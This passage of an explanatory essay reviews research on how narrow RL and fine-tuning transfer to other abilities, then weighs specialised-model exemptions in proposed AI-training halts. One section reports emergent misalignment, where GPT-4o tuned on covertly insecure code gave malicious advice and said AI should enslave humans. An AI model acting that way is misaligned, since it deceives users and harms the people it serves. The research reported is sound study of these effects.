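The improvement in programming is harder to explain away, because the base model already wrote correct programs for 29.7 percent of the problems. Cheng and colleagues found a smaller improvement, from 29.4 to 35.3 percent.

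### The same problems and a different model

Cheng and colleagues used RL to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and an instruction-tuned version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on nearly the same set of about 48,000 problems.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
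| GPQA | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Qwen got worse on six of the 14 and Gemma on ten, though a few of the changes were under a point. Gemma also gained little in mathematics, so it had less improvement to transfer to other subjects. The models differ in their developer and their earlier tuning, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

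The losses show that RL does not reliably preserve a model's other abilities. Qwen's score for following instructions stayed at about 70 in the earlier experiment but fell by nearly seven points in this one. On AIME 2024, a mathematics test, it reached 55.7 in the earlier experiment and 33.1 in this one, even though this one ran for more training steps. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how another will turn out.

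One tool-use failure involved a prompt for five facts about the physical characteristics of axolotls. The base model correctly made one call to a tool that supplies them. After mathematics training, Qwen made the same call but no longer stopped there. It went on to request the tool's output, generate the rest of the exchange itself and repeat the call, which the test marked wrong.

Cheng and colleagues also trained both models by SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B. Qwen got worse on ten of the 14 tests and Gemma on all 14. The researchers suggest that Qwen did better than Gemma because the teacher came from Qwen's own model family.

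Adding about 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's RL training raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test to 46.2, compared with 33.1 after training on mathematics alone. Its ACPBench score also rose, to 72.1, but the model got slightly worse still at following instructions and using tools.

### Reweighting strategies

To explain why the same training helps one model and hurts another, Cheng and colleagues treat answering a question as two steps. The model first picks a strategy, such as algebra or exhaustive search, and then carries it out. In their account, RL mainly changes how often the model picks each strategy it already has.

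Their theorem describes how training affects the strategies a model uses on a question outside the training set. Each training problem adds support to the strategies that solve it, and adds more if the model represents that problem internally as similar to the new question. After long training, the model uses only the strategies with the most total support, in the same relative proportions as in the base model.

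Suppose a base model faces a puzzle and picks algebra 30 percent of the time, checking cases 20 percent, working backwards 10 percent and guessing 40 percent. Mathematics training favors algebra and checking cases equally over the other two strategies. After training, the model uses algebra 60 percent of the time and checks cases 40 percent. If the puzzle can be solved only by checking cases, the model's chance of choosing the right strategy doubles from 20 to 40 percent. If it can be solved only by working backwards, that chance falls from 10 percent to zero.

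So the effect depends on the training problems, the new question and the base model's original preferences. SFT is riskier in this account because it reinforces only the strategies the teacher demonstrated. If the teacher always used algebra, the model would also stop checking cases.

The theorem assumes that the model's internal representation of questions stays fixed, but in a real network it changes, and nobody can list a real model's strategies in advance. The account explains how opposite results can arise, but developers can't yet use it to predict which abilities a planned training run will damage.

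Cheng and colleagues looked for signs of reweighting using 240 questions from mathematics, science and programming. Qwen answered each question 16 times before RL and 16 times after, and another language model sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. But 12.7 percent of the answers after RL used a strategy found in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's programs compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 written after RL used a faster search.

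This does not prove that RL created new strategies. If the base model used a strategy in 5 percent of its answers, a sample of 16 would not include it 44 percent of the time. A second sample of 16 from the base model would also have contained some strategies missing from the first.

Giving a model many more attempts is a better way to find out what it can already do. A model with a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 64 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, RL raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 15.7 to 33.5 percent, but the number of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 27 to 25. The base model had solved one of the two lost problems three times and the other only once, so the drop could be chance. Still, RL made the model more reliable on problems it could already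 solve, and there is no sign that it enabled the model to solve more of them.

BoxNet, a set of planning puzzles about moving coloured boxes to their targets, gave the opposite result. After mathematics training, Qwen's single-attempt success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent. Gemma's single-attempt success rate fell from 9.1 to 7.3 percent, but the share it solved at least once rose from 16 to 30 percent. Gemma failed one puzzle on all 1,024 attempts before training and solved it on 749 afterwards.

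Reweighting can explain this if the base model's success rate on that puzzle was very low but above zero. The distinction matters less in practice, because a person using the base model would have concluded that it could not solve the puzzle, and after training on mathematics it usually could.

### Knowledge does not follow

Strategies such as checking cases are useful in many subjects, whereas a fact about medicine or law is useful mainly in that field. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) surveyed models that developers had trained by RL on mathematics, programming or both, and its results fit this pattern. Accuracy rose by an average of 11.08 percent on mathematics tasks and 5.82 percent on programming tasks, but there was no effect on knowledge-heavy tasks (−0.27 percent). Models trained only on code improved more in mathematics (15.44 percent) than in programming (9.49 percent).

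In the other direction, training on knowledge-heavy reasoning did improve performance in mathematics and programming. This is probably because legal or medical problems require both facts and step-by-step reasoning, while mathematics problems give practice only in the reasoning.

### Games that improve mathematics

Training on games is a stricter test of transfer to mathematics, because a game like tic-tac-toe involves no algebra. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), language models played against themselves at tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game, and were rewarded only for winning. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 34.0 to 44.5 percent on eight tests, six of them in mathematics. Training on poker alone raised its score to 43.4 percent.

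Liu and colleagues think models learn habits of reasoning from playing games. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72 percent of its games and 71 percent of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values, such as the average gain from calling a bet, in 78 percent of its games but only 28 percent of its mathematics solutions. Playing against an opponent that moved at random did not help, so practice at formatting answers correctly was not enough.

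Models that already had reasoning or instruction training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 1.4. Ordinary tuning would therefore probably have produced much of the gain seen in base models.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 29 families of games, 26 of them written by a language model. Qwen3-4B-Base first learned to imitate Qwen3-32B's play and reasoning, then trained by playing against itself. Its average on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5 to 62.5 percent after the imitation and to 64.9 percent after the self-play. Imitation therefore accounted for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, and training on the same amount of Qwen3-32B's reasoning about ordinary problems brought the score to 60.8 percent. These results suggest that the larger model's reasoning may have mattered more than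 the games it was applied to.

Two other results in *GameSmith* help interpret that gain. A copy trained on the same moves in the same format, but without the reasoning, fell to 28.8 percent, so the answer format alone cannot explain the gain, although training a model to answer without reasoning would be harmful in any case. Variety also mattered, as increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, with the number of recorded games held constant, raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5 percent.

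The choice of model mattered here too. Mistral-Nemo, a tuned model from the French company Mistral, averaged 43.1 percent before this training. Its average was 42.7 after imitating play at the three *SPIRAL* games and 42.9 after self-play. The larger set of games raised it to 48.8, but imitation alone on ordinary reasoning problems raised it to 53.7.

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used RL, without a teacher, to train Qwen3.5-4B on 100 single-player games drawn as grids of text symbols. They then tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles.

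| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.0% |
| 100 programming problems | 59.0% |
| 100 mathematics problems | 62.3% |
| 100 games | 63.5% |

The model also improved on the puzzles that were not games, but part of the gain may come from finishing more answers within the length limit. Before training, 22.6 percent of its answers hit the limit, and afterwards 6.5 percent did. Training on mathematics or programming also reduced unfinished answers, so this does not explain the ranking. The lead over mathematics training is only 1.2 points, based on one training run of each kind, and 100 problems is a very small amount of mathematics.

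The gain did not extend to harder tasks. On recent competition mathematics, the model scored 78.6 percent before training on the games and 78.4 percent after. Its score fell from 9.6 to 7.2 percent on one test of repairing real software and rose from 8.0 to 8.9 percent on another, but both changes could be due to chance.

*REASONING GYM* (2025), which introduced those puzzles, reports that models trained on its game puzzles improved by 21.8 percent in algebra while remaining poor at the games. The improvement can hardly have come from skill at games. The models may have learned to work through a problem and finish it, which their pretraining had already made possible. The networks that learned text faster after practising on brackets or cellular automata had no such pretraining.

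### Narrow data that changed a model's character

The effects of training can also spread to behavior that has little to do with ability. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, mathematics training made Qwen less likely to refuse harmful requests, although none of the problems concerned harm.

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a much more extreme case, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The tuned model gave malicious advice in ordinary conversation and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did.

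GPT-4o could already write insecure code, and the fine-tuning was not meant to teach it any new skill. The fine-tuning changed what the model tended to do. Something like reweighting may explain this change, since web training data includes plenty of text by and about malicious people. The apparent purpose of the code mattered more than the code itself, because the same flawed programs did not produce the effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class.

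## Whether specialised models would stay narrow if general-purpose training stopped

Some proposals would halt the training of more powerful general AI but let work on specialised models continue. The case for such an exemption is short:

- A model becomes generally capable by training on broad data.
- Training for one domain does not supply such data, so the model stays narrow however good it becomes at its job.
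- The dangers that would justify a halt come from general capability.
- Developers can therefore keep building domain models during a halt without producing dangerous general AI.

The argument that specialised models would stay narrow is strongest for models trained from random weights on only one kind of data. Othello-GPT learned a single game, and Evo 2 learned to pick up patterns from examples but no facts about the world outside genomes. However, a "domain model" can also be a chatbot that a company has tuned to answer doctors' questions, which was already broad before the tuning.

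### What two proposals would stop and allow

The more restrictive proposal is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than some 2025 models took to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could examine all the training code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations.

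A technical body could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, and an exempt training run could exceed the 10²⁴ limit. Either the United States or China could veto an exemption. The draft also restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose systems, but encourages application-specific work in fields such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics. People could keep using existing general-purpose models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is a shorter version of the proposal.

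The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a limit a thousand times higher in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ operations, which no trained system had reached when he wrote. Below the cap, he worries most about systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under his proposal, their developers would need approval for a safety plan before training and would be liable for any harm the systems caused, even without being at fault. Developers of narrow, weak or passive systems could claim a "safe harbour", where ordinary liability rules would apply. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, so its regulation would stay roughly as it is now.

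| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
| Further training of an existing model | Up to 10²³ operations per run | Counts towards one total with the original training |
| Oversight begins at | 10²² operations | 10²⁵ operations, or earlier for risky uses |
| Treatment of domain models | Exceptions, even above the limit | Lighter liability and regulation, but no exception to the cap |
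| Research into general methods | Restricted | No general ban |

The draft treaty depends more heavily than Aguirre's plan on the argument for exempting domain models, because it would stop most progress in general AI while allowing very large specialised models. Aguirre's plan would also permit broad models that stayed under the cap and that their developers could control.

Neither limit on computation separates broad models from narrow ones. Training Evo 2 took more than twice as much computation as the draft treaty's limit, so a model of that size would need an exception. GPT-3 is much broader, but training it took well under the limit, and a developer could train a similar model with the inspectors' approval. Someone therefore has to judge how general a model is.

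Aguirre's examples in *Keep the Future Human* show how difficult it can be to judge how general a model is. He classes MuZero as strongly general, although only its training method was general and each trained network played a single game. He classes image generators as not strongly general, but researchers have since adapted one to a range of vision tasks.

### Tuning a model that is already broad

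Most of the specialised models that beat general models at language tasks, such as Bridgewater's, began as general models. Their breadth came from pretraining, so the case for exempting them from a halt depends on how much more capable further tuning could make them, not on whether narrow data produces narrow models.

The draft treaty would allow a good deal of tuning. By the usual estimate, 10²² operations would train a model with 14 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens. If every attempt in Qwen3-14B-Base's mathematics training had been 10,000 tokens long, one pass through the problems would have used about 7.5 billion tokens. A developer could repeat that more than ten times without seeking permission. The treaty's limits also apply to each run, and its definitions do not say that successive runs on the same model are counted together.

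Aguirre closes this gap by counting all the computation that went into a model. A tuned model's total includes the training of its base model, and a distilled model's total includes the training of its teacher. A company could not keep improving a model that had nearly reached the cap under a new name, but it could still do a great deal of tuning on a base model that was well below the cap.

In experiments with narrow tuning, gains outside the target domain were uneven, and some abilities got worse. But reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is one of the main ways developers have improved general reasoning models. An exemption for "mathematics" or "programming" could therefore let them continue much of the work that a halt is meant to stop. An exemption for protein models that start from random weights would carry far less of this risk.

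### Domains that require knowledge of the world

A model trained from scratch may still need broad data to do its permitted job well. Aguirre acknowledges this for driving, which he calls nominally narrow. In his view, a small system can drive fairly reliably, but driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the real world. Waymo's driverless taxis suggest that maps, rules and safe stops can replace some of this knowledge, at least on the roads where the company operates.

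Translation is a harder case. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler points out that translation systems train on open-ended collections of text and could benefit from extensive knowledge of the world. For example, knowing whether the people in a story are fishing or borrowing money helps a system translate the word "bank". He argues that such a system can still be safe, because limiting its task does not require limiting its knowledge.

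Training a translator on a large amount of text may be a good way to build a translation service, but it undermines an exemption for narrow models. With enough text, the translator would have much the same knowledge as a general language model, and only its instructions and interface would confine it to translating. Someone who obtained the weights could tune it for another purpose.

The exceptions in the draft treaty have the same weakness because they name activities rather than kinds of data. "Medical technology" could mean a network that reads X-rays or one that discusses a patient's work, family and finances before recommending treatment. Inspectors could distinguish the two by examining the training data, which the draft already lets them see for larger runs. A rule that exempted kinds of data, such as protein sequences or medical scans, would be easier to enforce than one that exempted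 medicine as a whole. It would also rule out some useful models, though existing general models could do some of the same tasks.

### Combining many specialists

Even if every new model stayed narrow, developers could connect them. Drexler expected general AI to arrive this way, as a growing collection of services instead of a single agent. A self-driving car, for example, needs components for vision and planning, and if its designers add speech recognition and language interpretation, passengers can tell it where to go. As developers automate more tasks, they also automate parts of AI research, so the collection gets better at producing new services. A customer with an unusual request gets either an existing service or a new one developed for it.

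Drexler called the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, and wrote that "the 'C' in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the 'G' in AGI". He saw no compelling reason to also build a single self-modifying agent, since the services could already do whatever people would want such an agent to do.

If this account is right, the exemption would defeat its own purpose. Developers who were free to build every specialised service, including services for AI development, would eventually have general AI without training a general model. The draft treaty would prevent part of this by restricting research that advances general methods, but it would not stop people from connecting many permitted models.

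Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, doubted that such a collection could compete. His *Comments on CAIS* argues that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can rival a unified agent. If a project passes through ten services and each hand-off loses an essential detail 5 percent of the time, only about 60 percent of projects would keep all their essential details. A single agent that kept track of the whole project might avoid many of those losses.

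Drexler replies that this kind of criticism starts from an imagined unified system and asks how to divide it, whereas engineers start with components and join them. A unified agent would need the same functions internally, where people would find them harder to inspect. The components also need not be very narrow. Language models later showed that one network can do a wide range of tasks. In 2023 Drexler accepted that they had weakened his argument significantly, though not decisively, and noted that developers still adapt general models to particular roles.

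Results since then support a mixture of the two views. In astrophysics and genomics, agents built on general models closed most of the gap with specialists once they could use the specialists' weights. A general model did the coordinating, and existing general models would remain in use during a halt, so people could still connect them to new specialists. The combined system would improve one field at a time. For example, a better protein model would improve the system's work in biology but do little for its legal advice.

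Ngo's objection gives the exemption some support, because a clumsy collection of specialists would be less capable than the general agent that the halt prevents. It also implies that a government or company that broke the halt and trained a unified agent could gain a large advantage over those still using specialists.

Aguirre would like developers to build highly general and capable systems from parts that people can monitor and that are not individually close to general AI. His cap would still apply, because he counts the computation behind every network that contributes to an output. A hundred specialists that each took 10²⁵ operations to train would reach the cap if they all contributed to the same answer. In this plan, oversight of the whole system matters more than the narrowness of its parts. Drexler also warns that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour,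 and that people could deliberately use them to build a dangerous agent.

### Methods that spread to other fields

Research on a narrow problem can produce a method that works on broad ones. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, and the transformer became the basis of general language models. Translation researchers also used mixture-of-experts designs, which have since spread to models that handle several media. Drexler reports that such designs could increase a model's capacity 100- to 1,000-fold with little extra computation.

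Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training, because a fixed limit on computation would permit much more capable models as algorithms improved. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and another that the transformer alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2. If the yearly trend continued for four years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today.

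The restriction is hard to apply to domain work. The draft permits research on specific applications if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities, but researchers often cannot know whether a method will do so until someone tries it elsewhere. A chemist who finds a way to train models on fewer examples might have improved only chemistry models, or every model. To address this, the draft would require all training runs above 10²² operations to use only techniques from an approved list. Inspectors could keep a new method off the list, but anyone could test it in smaller runs, and a ban on sharing it would come too late if the chemist had already published it.

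### The case for accepting some leakage

Defenders of an exemption can accept that it would let some general capability through, provided this happened slowly enough to notice and on a small enough scale to tolerate. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. A hidden group with a cluster just below that limit would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations. A larger project that pretended to be medical research would have to show inspectors its data and code, and a model meant to read scans would have no obvious need for trillions of words of web text. The technical body could also pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities.

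Narrow models also offer benefits that would be hard to give up. Aguirre notes that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Even if GPT-4 had taken 10²⁶ operations, AlphaFold would have needed 10²¹, a tenth of the amount at which the draft treaty's oversight begins. He argues that biologists, chemists and doctors could make rapid progress with such tools, but accepts that some cures would take longer without more general AI, which he considers a real drawback. Governments may also be more willing to join a treaty if their hospitals and car makers can keep developing AI.

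The main difficulty is that slow progress can add up over a long halt, and Scher and colleagues want one that could last for decades. Suppose exempt research sustained only a tenth of the current rate of progress in training methods, measured on a logarithmic scale. The computation needed for a given ability would fall by about 10 percent a year, or by a factor of nine over 20 years. The draft lets the coalition lower its limits to compensate, but each reduction would put more of the specialised models that the exemption was supposed to protect over the limits, so the exceptions would have to cover more and more of the permitted work.

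### Narrow models that are dangerous anyway

A model can also be dangerous without being general. Aguirre gives the example of an expert virology system, which he would regulate more strictly than other narrow and passive models. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A network that only designs viruses could not do that, but a person could supply the plan. The draft also encourages drug discovery, which draws on some of the same knowledge as designing poisons.

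Limits on computation do little to reduce this risk, because a harmful biological model may be small. Some mid-sized protein models predict the effects of mutations better than much larger ones do, and the draft would let anyone train a model using fewer than 10²² operations without approval. Regulators would need rules about particular data and uses, whether or not general-purpose training stopped.

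Such rules may work better on a narrow model than on a broad one. Leaving certain viral genomes out of Evo 2's training data worked because the model had no textbooks or articles to learn the missing material from. The protection lasts only until someone trains the model further on those genomes, and that training run could easily be too small for the draft treaty's inspectors to detect.
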